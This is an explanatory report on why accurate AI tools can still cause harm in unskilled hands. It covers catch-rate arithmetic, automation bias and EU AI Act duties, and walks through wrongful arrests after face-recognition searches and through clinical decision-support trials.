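# Operator Skill and the Safety of AI Tools: What Developers Can Require, Test and Monitor

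## Why an accurate tool can be unsafe in unskilled hands

Many AI tools used at work give advice, such as a suggested diagnosis, a ranked set of similar faces or a draft medical note, and leave the decision to a person. Developers usually describe the quality of such a tool by its benchmark accuracy, which is how often it is right on a fixed test set with no human user. The field outcome is what happens to the people affected, such as patients and suspects, when the tool is used in practice. A tool with high benchmark accuracy can still lead to bad field outcomes, because its user may give it a poor input, misread the result or act without checking. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) writes that people seldom examine the assumption that a model's accuracy transfers to the clinician using it. Much of the evidence against this assumption comes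 from wrongful arrests after face searches and from trials with physicians.

Operator competence is the ability to give the tool suitable inputs and to interpret, check and correctly act on its output. Benchmarks test the tool without an operator, so a developer cannot use them to measure operator competence.

### From the developer to the person affected

The developer is the company that builds the AI model or tool and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool, such as a police department, hospital or clinic. The operator is the person within the deployer who runs the tool and reads its output. Often the output then goes to a recipient who acts on it without having run the tool, such as an officer who receives a match from another agency or a doctor who finds a machine's reading in a patient's file. The person affected may never learn that anyone used a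 tool.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer as "operators" under the EU's AI Act. An operator in that legal sense is usually an organisation, not the individual at the screen.

### One use in eight steps

Suppose a clinic uses software to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The first step is user training, which the clinic may or may not give a nurse before the nurse uses the software. The second is the choice of input. The nurse places the electrodes and decides whether the recording is clean enough to use, because a patient's shivering can make the trace look like an irregular heartbeat. The nurse then submits the recording (the query), and the software returns its output, "atrial fibrillation", a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke.

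The next step is interpretation, in which someone has to work out whether those two words are a diagnosis or a prompt for a doctor to look. For verification, the doctor reads the trace itself, repeats the recording or compares it with an older one. The action is prescribing a blood thinner or deciding not to. The outcome is what happens to the patient, who may avoid a stroke or may risk bleeding from a drug for a condition she never had.

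*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. That software is much older than today's models, but a wrong output still reaches patients in the same way, when a clinician accepts it and acts on it.

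How much of the route a developer can see depends mostly on where the tool runs. If the developer hosts it, queries and outputs pass through the developer's servers, but if the customer runs it on its own machines, the developer receives only what the customer sends. The table below is based only on reasoning from this difference, and a contract, a privacy rule or an extra feature could change any row.

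| Step | Developer hosts the tool | Customer runs the tool |
|---|---|---|
| User training | Not visible | Not visible |
| Choice of input | Only the input submitted, not the alternatives | Not visible |
| Query | Visible | Not visible |
| Output | Visible | Not visible |
| Interpretation | Not visible | Not visible |
| Verification | Only clicks and edits inside the tool | Not visible |
| Action | Only if someone records it in the tool | Not visible |
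| Outcome | Not visible | Not visible |

Even a developer that hosts the tool sees only the input and output of each use, and very little of what happens before or after. Its logs may contain the recording and the words "atrial fibrillation" but no indication of whether a cardiologist or a receptionist read them. Any monitoring after release has to deal with this gap.

### Competence as part of the error rate

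A wrong output does no harm if someone stops it in time. The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that people stop before they cause harm, and it enters the risk of a tool on equal terms with the quality of the model:

**harmful errors per use = model error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

Suppose a clinic's AI tool is wrong in 10% of uses and the staff catch 80% of its errors. In 1,000 uses it makes 100 errors, of which 20 go uncaught and cause harm. The developer then releases a better model that is wrong in only 5% of uses, but the staff come to trust it and catch only 40% of its errors. It makes 50 errors in 1,000 uses, and 30 of them cause harm. The staff would have to catch at least 60% of the new model's errors for it to do no more harm than the old one.

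The arithmetic does not require the catch rate to fall when a model improves, but one experiment with professionals found a similar effect. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, for which he had test scores. Some recruiters received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and all knew which kind they had. The recruiters with the better algorithm judged less accurately, spent less time on each application and more often accepted the recommendation.

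Dell'Acqua explains this with a small model. Checking takes effort, so people check only when the machine's signal leaves enough doubt to make it worthwhile. A more precise machine leaves that much doubt less often, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes goes unexamined. The model assumes that people who make the effort always get the right answer, which overestimates them. In the limiting case of a perfect algorithm, the best policy would be never to check.

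Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very damaging, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so highly accurate output can take more effort to verify. The paper also gives a reason to consider total harm as well as harm per use. If AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

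An operator's skill can change the catch rate while the tool stays the same. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write Python functions with an AI coding agent, and planted defects that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They caught and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, about 39%. Self-described beginners caught 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. In the formula, this means that beginners let through 83% of the agent's hidden errors and advanced programmers 43%, so the same agent was about twice as dangerous in the beginners' hands. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size. Experience with AI agents, as opposed to experience with Python, made no detectable difference.

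Two other findings from this experiment suggest that operators may not notice when a task is beyond their skill. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a single correct output came in between. Those eleven tasks came from six people, so the evidence for this drop is weak.

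The formula leaves some things out, and it is easy to misuse.

- The model error rate has to be the rate in the field. Blurred photographs and badly recorded traces can push it well above the benchmark figure.
- The catch rate has to come from the tool's own errors. A doctor who is right 90% of the time when working alone will not necessarily catch 90% of the software's mistakes, because both may fail on the same hard cases, or the doctor may defer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) identifies such correlated errors as the most dangerous situation and treats benchmark results as one component of a wider reliability analysis. The paper is more hopeful about AI that audits human work, where it expects the two sets of errors to be largely unrelated.
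- Good advice that people reject does not appear in the formula at all. An operator who ignored every output would have a perfect catch rate and no use for the tool. This is a practical concern: in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the United States Military Academy with the general public, both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

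### Automation bias

One reason for a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this bias to users overlooking cues that signal an error or regarding the system as superior to their own judgement. Researchers often measure it by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed to the system's wrong answer, as described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology.

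That count misses errors of omission. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk on safety and regulatory review, Stein (2026) describes a reviewer who fails to act because the system issued no prompt. The reviewer takes the lack of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong, but the system may be unable to detect the problem.

The strength of the bias among professionals remains uncertain. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Most of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. Where domain experts did realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker or absent. But *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice lowered dermatology professionals' performance from 51% to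 44%. Professionals who were right at first kept their answer about 85% of the time after seeing wrong AI advice, compared with 67% for lay people on an art task. Because the tasks differed, the gap between the two groups does not measure the effect of expertise.

### Three kinds of competence

Input skill is the ability to choose and prepare what goes into the tool, for example by placing electrodes correctly or recognising that a photograph is too poor to search with. It affects the first term of the formula, because a bad input makes the tool wrong more often. Care with the output cannot fully make up for a bad input, particularly when the person who receives the result never sees the input.

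Interpretation skill is knowing what an output means and what conclusions it supports. A ranked list of faces has a top match whether or not the right person is in the database. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The coding experiment suggests that much of this skill is knowledge of the field, which a short course on the tool cannot supply.

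Whether operators have the time and authority to check a tool's output depends more on their workplace than on them. Checking can work very well when there is time for it. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, although omissions were harder to spot than mistakes on the page. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A doctor with twenty patients a day would need an hour and a half, and the doctor's employer decides whether to allow that time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

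In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the 141 British general practitioners who use such software reported correcting nearly all of the documentation it generated, and 16% reported correcting a tenth of it or less. Some of this variation may come from differences in the software and the patients, which the survey cannot separate from differences in how carefully the doctors check.

Operators need the authority to overrule a tool as much as they need the time to check it. A nurse who sees that a reading is wrong but isn't allowed to overrule it protects the patient no better than a nurse who doesn't notice the error. Sánchez observes that an organisation can satisfy a rule requiring a "human in the loop" by having someone countersign a recommendation without examining it.

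### Whose problem it is

Some argue that deployers should be responsible for operator skill because they hire the staff, set their caseload and can discipline someone who skips a check, while developers see at best a fragment of each use. Stein's talk gives this view some support, since he calls automation bias a human-organisational reliability problem and "not a failure of AI models", as does *Article 26* in the European Commission's text, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article also makes deployers responsible for the quality of the input data they control.

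The other side holds that a developer who can foresee unskilled use must plan for it. A company that sells heart-reading software to small clinics knows that many of them have no cardiologist. The company also controls features that the clinic cannot change, such as the wording of the output and whether the software rejects a poor recording. CSET's summary of *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for the causes of automation bias in technical design as well as in users and organisations. *Article 9* in the Commission's text requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect the deployer to have. Providers must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only those they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

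European law thus gives each side part of what it wants. According to Sánchez, these duties will not apply until December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, including most medical devices.

The hardest cases concern the developer's instructions. Under the Commission's text of *Article 3*, a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies, and misuse is foreseeable when it may result from predictable human behaviour. A developer can therefore write "for trained cardiologists only" and turn the nurse's use into misuse. That use is still just as foreseeable, especially if the developer kept selling to clinics without cardiologists. Whether the developer should have done more depends on what would have worked. If training by the deployer reliably raises the catch rate, the first side has the better case.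 Otherwise, much of the responsibility returns to how the developer designs the tool and chooses its customers.

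## What went wrong in wrongful arrests after face searches

Wrongful arrests after face searches are among the best documented harms from an AI tool in everyday use. Lawsuits have made public emails, police reports and body-camera recordings that show how a search result passed from the person who ran the search to the officer who made the arrest. With these records, we can ask whether a better algorithm would have made a difference.

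### How a face search works

A one-to-many face search compares a photo of an unknown person with a large collection of photos of known people. The steps below come from ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over one of the arrests.

The operator submits a photo of the unknown person, called the probe image. The software finds the face and converts its features into a numerical code, or template. It compares this template with the template of every photo in the database and scores the similarity of each pair. It then returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces and can include dozens or even hundreds of people.

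At most one person on the list is the culprit, and that person may be far from the top. If the culprit has no photo in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and it may be impossible to tell this from the list.

A face search is less reliable when the probe image is low-resolution or shadowed, or when the head is turned or the face partly covered. Several of these faults together reduce reliability further. Probe images often come from surveillance cameras, whereas databases often hold driving-licence photos and mugshots taken face-on in good light.

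The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms submitted by developers. Its main one-to-many test uses well-lit portraits such as mugshots, along with smaller sets of webcam pictures and other less controlled photos. In its 2018 tests, which drew on 26.6 million photos, the best algorithm failed in about 0.2% of searches for people who were in the database. NIST has since tested newer algorithms. No officer chooses the photo or reads the list of possible matches in these benchmark tests.

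Accuracy also varies between groups of people. In a letter to a Maryland police department, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites 2019 NIST tests in which false matches were up to 100 times more common for images of Asian and Black people.

### Why a high score is not a probability of identity

A "93% match" sounds like a 93% chance that two photos show the same person. The score measures only how close two templates are. The chance that the police have the right person depends on something the software cannot measure, which is whether the culprit is in the database at all. For a search that always returns candidates:

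**chance the top candidate is the culprit = chance the culprit is in the database × chance the search ranks them first if so**

Suppose the first chance is 40% and the second 99%. The chance that the top face is the right person is then 0.40 × 0.99, or about 40%, so in about 60 of every 100 such searches the top face belongs to an innocent person. A developer could truthfully advertise the 99%. Raising it to 100% would barely change the chance of having the right person, but a poor probe image that lowered it to 60% would cut that chance to 24%.

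A high score is some evidence of a match, because true matches tend to score higher than false ones. That evidence is weaker when more innocent people would score as high, and their number grows with the database. FACES, a search system that police across Florida share, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one unrelated image in a million scored 93 or more against a given probe, a search of FACES would return about 38 such images. An officer who receives only the score of 93 cannot tell whether it is rare or common among strangers.

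A 40% chance that the top candidate is the right person is an excellent lead for a detective who began with millions of possible people. But the catch rate, meaning the share of innocent candidates whom police clear before an arrest, has to be very high. If police investigated the top candidate from each of 100 such searches and cleared 95% of the 60 innocent ones, they would still arrest three innocent people.

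### Angela Lipps, Fargo

In spring 2025 a woman used a fake identity card to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were working on a similar case. A West Fargo investigator ran a face search that returned a social media photo of Lipps, a Tennessee resident, as a possible lead, according to her later lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The search used the photo on the fake card.

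West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo's detectives. Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* that the detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also sent in the surveillance photos. He also pointed out that relying on the card was a mistake because the face on a fake ID may not belong to the person using it.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving-licence photo, and Lipps became a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Her public defender told KFGO, a local radio station, that the checks "kind of ended at that". Lipps says she differed from the woman in the video in build, facial features and tattoos, and that she had never been to North Dakota.

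Police arrested her on 14 July 2025. By the department's own timeline, a Fargo detective first interviewed her on 19 December (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). She went free a few days later, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee. She had spent more than five months in jail, although she acknowledges in her complaint that Tennessee held her for part of that time over alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter.

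The main failure was in how the detectives interpreted the search result, because they did not know which photo West Fargo had searched with. The algorithm may have made no mistake. It is unclear from public accounts whether the fake card carried a photo of a lookalike or one of Lipps copied from the internet. If the photo was of Lipps, even a perfect algorithm would have returned her name.

### Jason Killinger, Reno

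The Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, used face recognition to spot people it had banned. In September 2023 the system flagged Jason Killinger, a lorry driver and regular customer, as a man the casino had barred for sleeping on the premises. *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), the lawsuit filed by Killinger's lawyer, describes what followed, based largely on the arresting officer's body camera footage.

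A security guard greeted Killinger by the other man's first name, looked at his driving licence, apologised and left. Other guards then handcuffed him and called the police. They told the officer who came that the software had found a "100 percent match".

The officer had both men's licences to compare. The banned man was five years older and about 50 pounds lighter than Killinger, with hazel eyes rather than blue, and he had a different address, signature and class of licence. A records check found both licences valid. The officer decided that they belonged to one man with a contact at the licensing agency. He told his supervisor by phone that Killinger might be telling the truth, "which I doubt because their software is pretty cool". The supervisor advised an arrest and a fingerprint check, and the fingerprints proved Killinger's identity.

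The recording shows automation bias. The officer had good evidence against the software's result, but he invented a conspiracy to make the evidence fit. He also lacked basic knowledge of the tool. A casino system like this one checks every visitor against a short list of banned people, and very few visitors are on it. If a casino had 10,000 visitors, one of them banned, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent visitor in 10,000, about half of its alerts would be false.

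According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the Reno police had no policy on face recognition. The officer testified that the custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses. In a deposition in January 2026, he took full responsibility and said that the match had needed corroboration he did not have. By then he had attended a training session on the technology, and he said he would not make the same decision again.

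### Robert Dillon, Florida

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, alleges in his complaint that these photos became the probe image, although the investigator had access to the footage. The suspect's face was turned from the camera and partly in shadow, and photographing a screen adds glare and loses detail.

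The investigator circulated the pictures to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through FACES. The investigator noted the reply as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not check the quality of the image, attached no warning to the result and did not say how many other candidates the search had returned. According to the complaint, there is no sign that the investigator asked about any of this.

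Several facts suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. When the investigator phoned Dillon, he denied ever having visited the town and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A search of number-plate cameras found neither of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. But the manager picked Dillon from a photo lineup and was "100%" sure, though she had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl.

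The investigator sought a warrant six months after his last recorded work on the case. According to the complaint, he left out the phone call, the plate search and the "regular customer" remark, but included the 93%. He had never asked the restaurant for its mobile-order records, which might have included the real customer's name. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

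If the complaint is accurate, every kind of operator competence failed here, beginning with the photo of the screen. The plate search was a different sort of failure, because the investigator ordered a sensible check and then disregarded the answer. A course on face recognition might not have changed that.

### Kimberlee Williams, Maryland

More people handled the face search result that led to Kimberlee Williams's arrest than handled any of the others. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, a bank investigator sent a surveillance image to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back the name and photo of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

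The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from "facial recognition software". Ten days later he wrote to the other two counties that the impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", without mentioning software. The ACLU's letter shows that a detective in Anne Arundel County copied this sentence into her report. She compared Williams's old arrest photos with the bank's images, decided that they showed the same woman and applied for a warrant.

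A detective in the first county wrote in an email, copied to the Anne Arundel detective, that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that the police needed "a separate verification". The charging document is dated twelve days before that email, so the warning may have come too late to affect the application, but it came fourteen months before the arrest. Williams spent six months in jail, in Oklahoma and then Maryland, before the last county dropped its charges in December 2021. Her public Facebook posts had placed her in Oklahoma over Christmas.

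The detective who obtained the warrant may not have known that the suspect's name came from a face search. Training her to read similarity scores would not have helped, because she never saw one. She needed the ordinary skill of asking where a name had come from.

### Alvi Choudhury, England

The account of the British case comes from Choudhury's own solicitor, Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Thames Valley Police were looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes. A search of the Police National Database, which holds custody photos from across the country, linked a CCTV still to Choudhury, who lived more than 100 miles away in Southampton. He had no convictions, and his photo, which was over four years old, was in the database because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

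Thames Valley Police asked Hampshire's police to arrest him, and they held him for almost ten hours. When officers arrived to interview him, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. No one had properly compared his face with the picture until he was in custody.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had already tested the database's search tool and found that false positives were more common for some groups than others. Gould, citing a Home Office overview of December 2025, gives false-positive rates of 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men, and 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. Choudhury belongs to both high-rate groups. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee English and Welsh police forces, responded that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but that this was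 "more by luck than design".

These figures suggest that the tool made an error like this one more likely, but they do not explain why the police overlooked the distance, the age of the photo and, according to Gould, clear differences between the two faces.

### Acting on someone else's search

The officer who acted on the match was often a recipient, not the operator.

| Person arrested | Who ran the search | Who acted on the result | What the recipient received |
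|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | West Fargo police | Fargo detective | A possible suspect, with a misunderstanding about the probe image |
| Jason Killinger | Casino | Reno officer | "100 percent match" |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Jacksonville Beach investigator | "93% match" |
| Kimberlee Williams | Unknown member of an email list | County detective, through a bank investigator | "recognized as Kimberlee Williams" |
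| Alvi Choudhury | Unclear | Thames Valley officers, then Hampshire officers | A reported match, then a request to arrest |

The pattern holds clearly in the four American cases. In Choudhury's case, the arresting force received the match, but the officer who first accepted it may also have run the search. Five well-publicised cases cannot show how common the pattern is among all wrongful arrests, and arrests that involve several agencies may also be more likely to come to light through a lawsuit.

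They do show how information is lost when a search result is passed on. The person who runs a search can see the probe image, the other candidates and their scores, but the recipients above received only a name and perhaps a number. Zibolski said afterwards, in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, that his department did not know how West Fargo's system "is run or how it's overseen". A developer's logs will not contain the email in which a sergeant reported a score as a "match". A developer that trains only its registered users will also miss most of the people in the table's third column.

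### How a lineup turns one error into two

Police often follow a face search by showing the candidate's photo to a witness, usually among five others. If the witness picks the candidate, that identification depends heavily on the search result, even though the two appear to be independent pieces of evidence.

A face search finds the people in a database who look most like the culprit, so when it is wrong, it returns an innocent person who resembles the culprit. Police then put this candidate's photo in a lineup and choose the other photos, called fillers, to resemble the candidate. Their only photo of the culprit is the one they used for the search. The candidate will usually look more like the culprit than any of the fillers, so a witness who remembers the culprit well has good reason to pick the wrong person.

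An example with invented numbers shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose the suspect has a 40% chance of being guilty, as in the earlier example, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. In an ordinary lineup, they might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 60% of the time, a pick raises it only to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.36), or 47%. The detective cannot tell the two cases apart, because the witness is confident in both.

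In an early example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face search matched a shoplifter on video to a photo from Williams's expired driving licence. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the detective showed a lineup to a security consultant who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same grainy video. The lineup could therefore add little, if any, evidence to the search result. Williams spent about thirty hours in custody.

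Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a lineup after a face search misled a witness. In others, including those of Lipps and Kimberlee Williams, the officer compared the photos personally. An officer can be misled in the same way, because the software has already selected for resemblance. Even professional face examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on simulated tasks, according to the complaint in Dillon's case. After Detroit's third such arrest became public, its police chief said that presenting the person "who looks most like the suspect" could taint a lineup, and the city later barred arrests based only on a face search and a lineup.

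A useful second check has to draw on evidence other than appearance, such as phone location, bank records, fingerprints or travel history. Looking like the culprit does not make this evidence more likely to implicate someone.

### The number of known cases

In April 2026 Yu and Wessler listed fourteen people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after relying on a false face-search result. By June the complaint in Dillon's case put the number at fifteen. The fifteenth was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a wrong result. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

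That makes at least sixteen, though sources differ on the total. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896*, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, includes Jason Vernau, who was jailed for three days in Miami and is not on the ACLU's list. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on a man she calls "Nick", whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested. He may be an additional case, or he may already be counted under his real name.

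These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate. The count of wrongful arrests is a minimum, because many people never learn that a face search led the police to them. The warrant application in Kimberlee Williams's case did not mention one. Her arrest in June 2021 did not become public until April 2026, and Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. Other cases remain unresolved. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Lynch in 2015 after a low-confidence result from FACES. He maintained that the match was false but could not obtain the records he needed to challenge it. He is not on Yu and Wessler's list.

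The number of searches is unknown as well. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 a month, or roughly 100,000 a year, and it is one system among many. Dividing the sixteen known cases by a guess at the national total would give a tiny figure that mostly measured how seldom such errors come to light. It would also mix searches that led to an arrest with searches that did not. The rise from the eight cases that the *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 does not prove that wrongful arrests are becoming more frequent, because the count depends on which errors come to light. Some of the cases added since then are older than that report.

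### Software, training or incentives

Some critics put most of the blame on the software and its databases. Without a false match, police would have had no reason to suspect Dillon or Kimberlee Williams. Most of the people on Yu and Wessler's list are Black. This could be because false matches are more common for Black faces, because police run more searches for Black suspects, or because police hold more mugshots of Black people. Sixteen cases are too few to separate these causes.

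Better software would reduce the number of false leads, particularly if it rejected probe images like the one in Dillon's case, but it could not identify a culprit whose photo is not in the database. The Lipps case also allows a rough comparison of how two departments handled the same search result. West Fargo's detectives, who were investigating a similar crime to Fargo's, told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone. The departments' other evidence may have differed, but the search result alone did not force an arrest.

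The case for blaming poor training is strongest in Reno, where there was no policy, the officer thought software could be 100% certain, and a training session apparently changed his mind. He described that change as a defendant in a lawsuit, so his statement is weak evidence that training works. Fargo's police chief also called his department's errors "a big training issue" in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, and he tightened the rules for searches.

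But most of the missed checks required no knowledge of face recognition. Lipps, Dillon, Kimberlee Williams and Choudhury all lived far from the crime, and any detective knows to ask whether a suspect could have been there. The detectives did not ask, or ignored the answer, which suggests that they had little reason to check. An arrest closed a case, and if it was a mistake, the person arrested suffered for it. Each agency could also shift responsibility to another. Zibolski first defended the Lipps investigation by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed it. Jacksonville Beach's police said that the decision to go ahead with a warrant was solely the prosecutor's. The deputy who arrested Dillon told him, "This isn't our investigation".

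This explanation fits the Dillon case best, where the investigator allegedly left out evidence he had gathered himself. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody has measured these officers' incentives and automation bias could produce the same conduct. The causes probably worked together. The software returned an innocent person who was a plausible match, an officer overestimated what the match meant, and nobody who handled the case afterward had a strong reason to check.

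Police reply that a match is only a lead. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, rejected the claim that it had failed to train officers as "patently false". In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026), the office stated that results "are never 'matches'", that its training makes clear officers must investigate independently, and that only the officer who failed to do so is liable. Police have a fair point, because on the earlier arithmetic a face search is a good source of leads but a poor basis for an arrest. Written rules often reflect that. Jacksonville Beach's order, for example, described FACES results as "strictly investigative leads".

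But the rule has a poor record as a safeguard. According to the ACLU's letter, police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. The sergeant who reported a "93% match" worked at an agency whose sheriff has said he would throw out anyone who offered a face-recognition hit as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach's order also told officers to make their "own identity determination" without explaining what would count as one. An officer could therefore show the candidate's photo to a witness and believe he had followed the rule.

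## What trials of clinical decision support show

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis, test or treatment. Trials compare clinicians who have such a tool with clinicians who do not, so researchers can measure how often it changes a decision for better or worse. They cannot measure this from the arrest records. Most trials use vignettes, or written descriptions of patients, and have experts score the answers, but a few follow real patients.

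### Strong models, smaller gains

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then a leading language model, made physicians better at diagnosis. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without it. Both groups could also use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Each physician had an hour for up to six difficult vignettes, based on real patients whose cases had never been public. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in.

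The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment for differences between cases, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

"Alone" is slightly misleading, because the researchers had refined the prompt and pasted in each vignette with its questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts. They may have received worse answers because they asked badly, which would be a failure of input skill, or they may have rejected good answers, which would be a failure of interpretation. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure which happened. Physicians who already used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, and the others gained nothing,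 but the groups were too small to show that experience made the difference.

The same group got a better result with a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 92 physicians what they would do next for a patient, for example after a scan revealed an unexpected lump in the lung. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The percentages are low because the marking scheme gave credit for every reasonable answer the experts could think of. The physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

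Graders in this trial did not deduct marks for wrong answers. Language models write at length, and the researchers acknowledge that physicians who used one may have scored better simply by writing more. This could also explain why the two trials differ, since a physician can add a model's extra suggestions to a plan without deciding whether each is right, but has to choose a final diagnosis.

Both trials used a model that is now old, but a more recent study found a similar gap with a specialised tool. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for patients with no obvious best treatment. Each physician planned three cases unaided, three with a searchable reference library and three with an AI tool that drew on the same library. The average scores were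 53.4, 61.1 and 66.3 out of 100, so the library alone accounted for more than half of the improvement. The tool's own plans were shorter but scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. The score counts how many of the experts' requirements a plan mentions, so it doesn't measure how a patient would fare. Some of the authors work for a medical technology company.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

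An average score doesn't show what happens when the tool is wrong, so some researchers plant errors to study those cases. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Next to each image they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

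| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, and experience made a large difference only when they were wrong. A developer who tested this system only on images it graded correctly would miss this difference.

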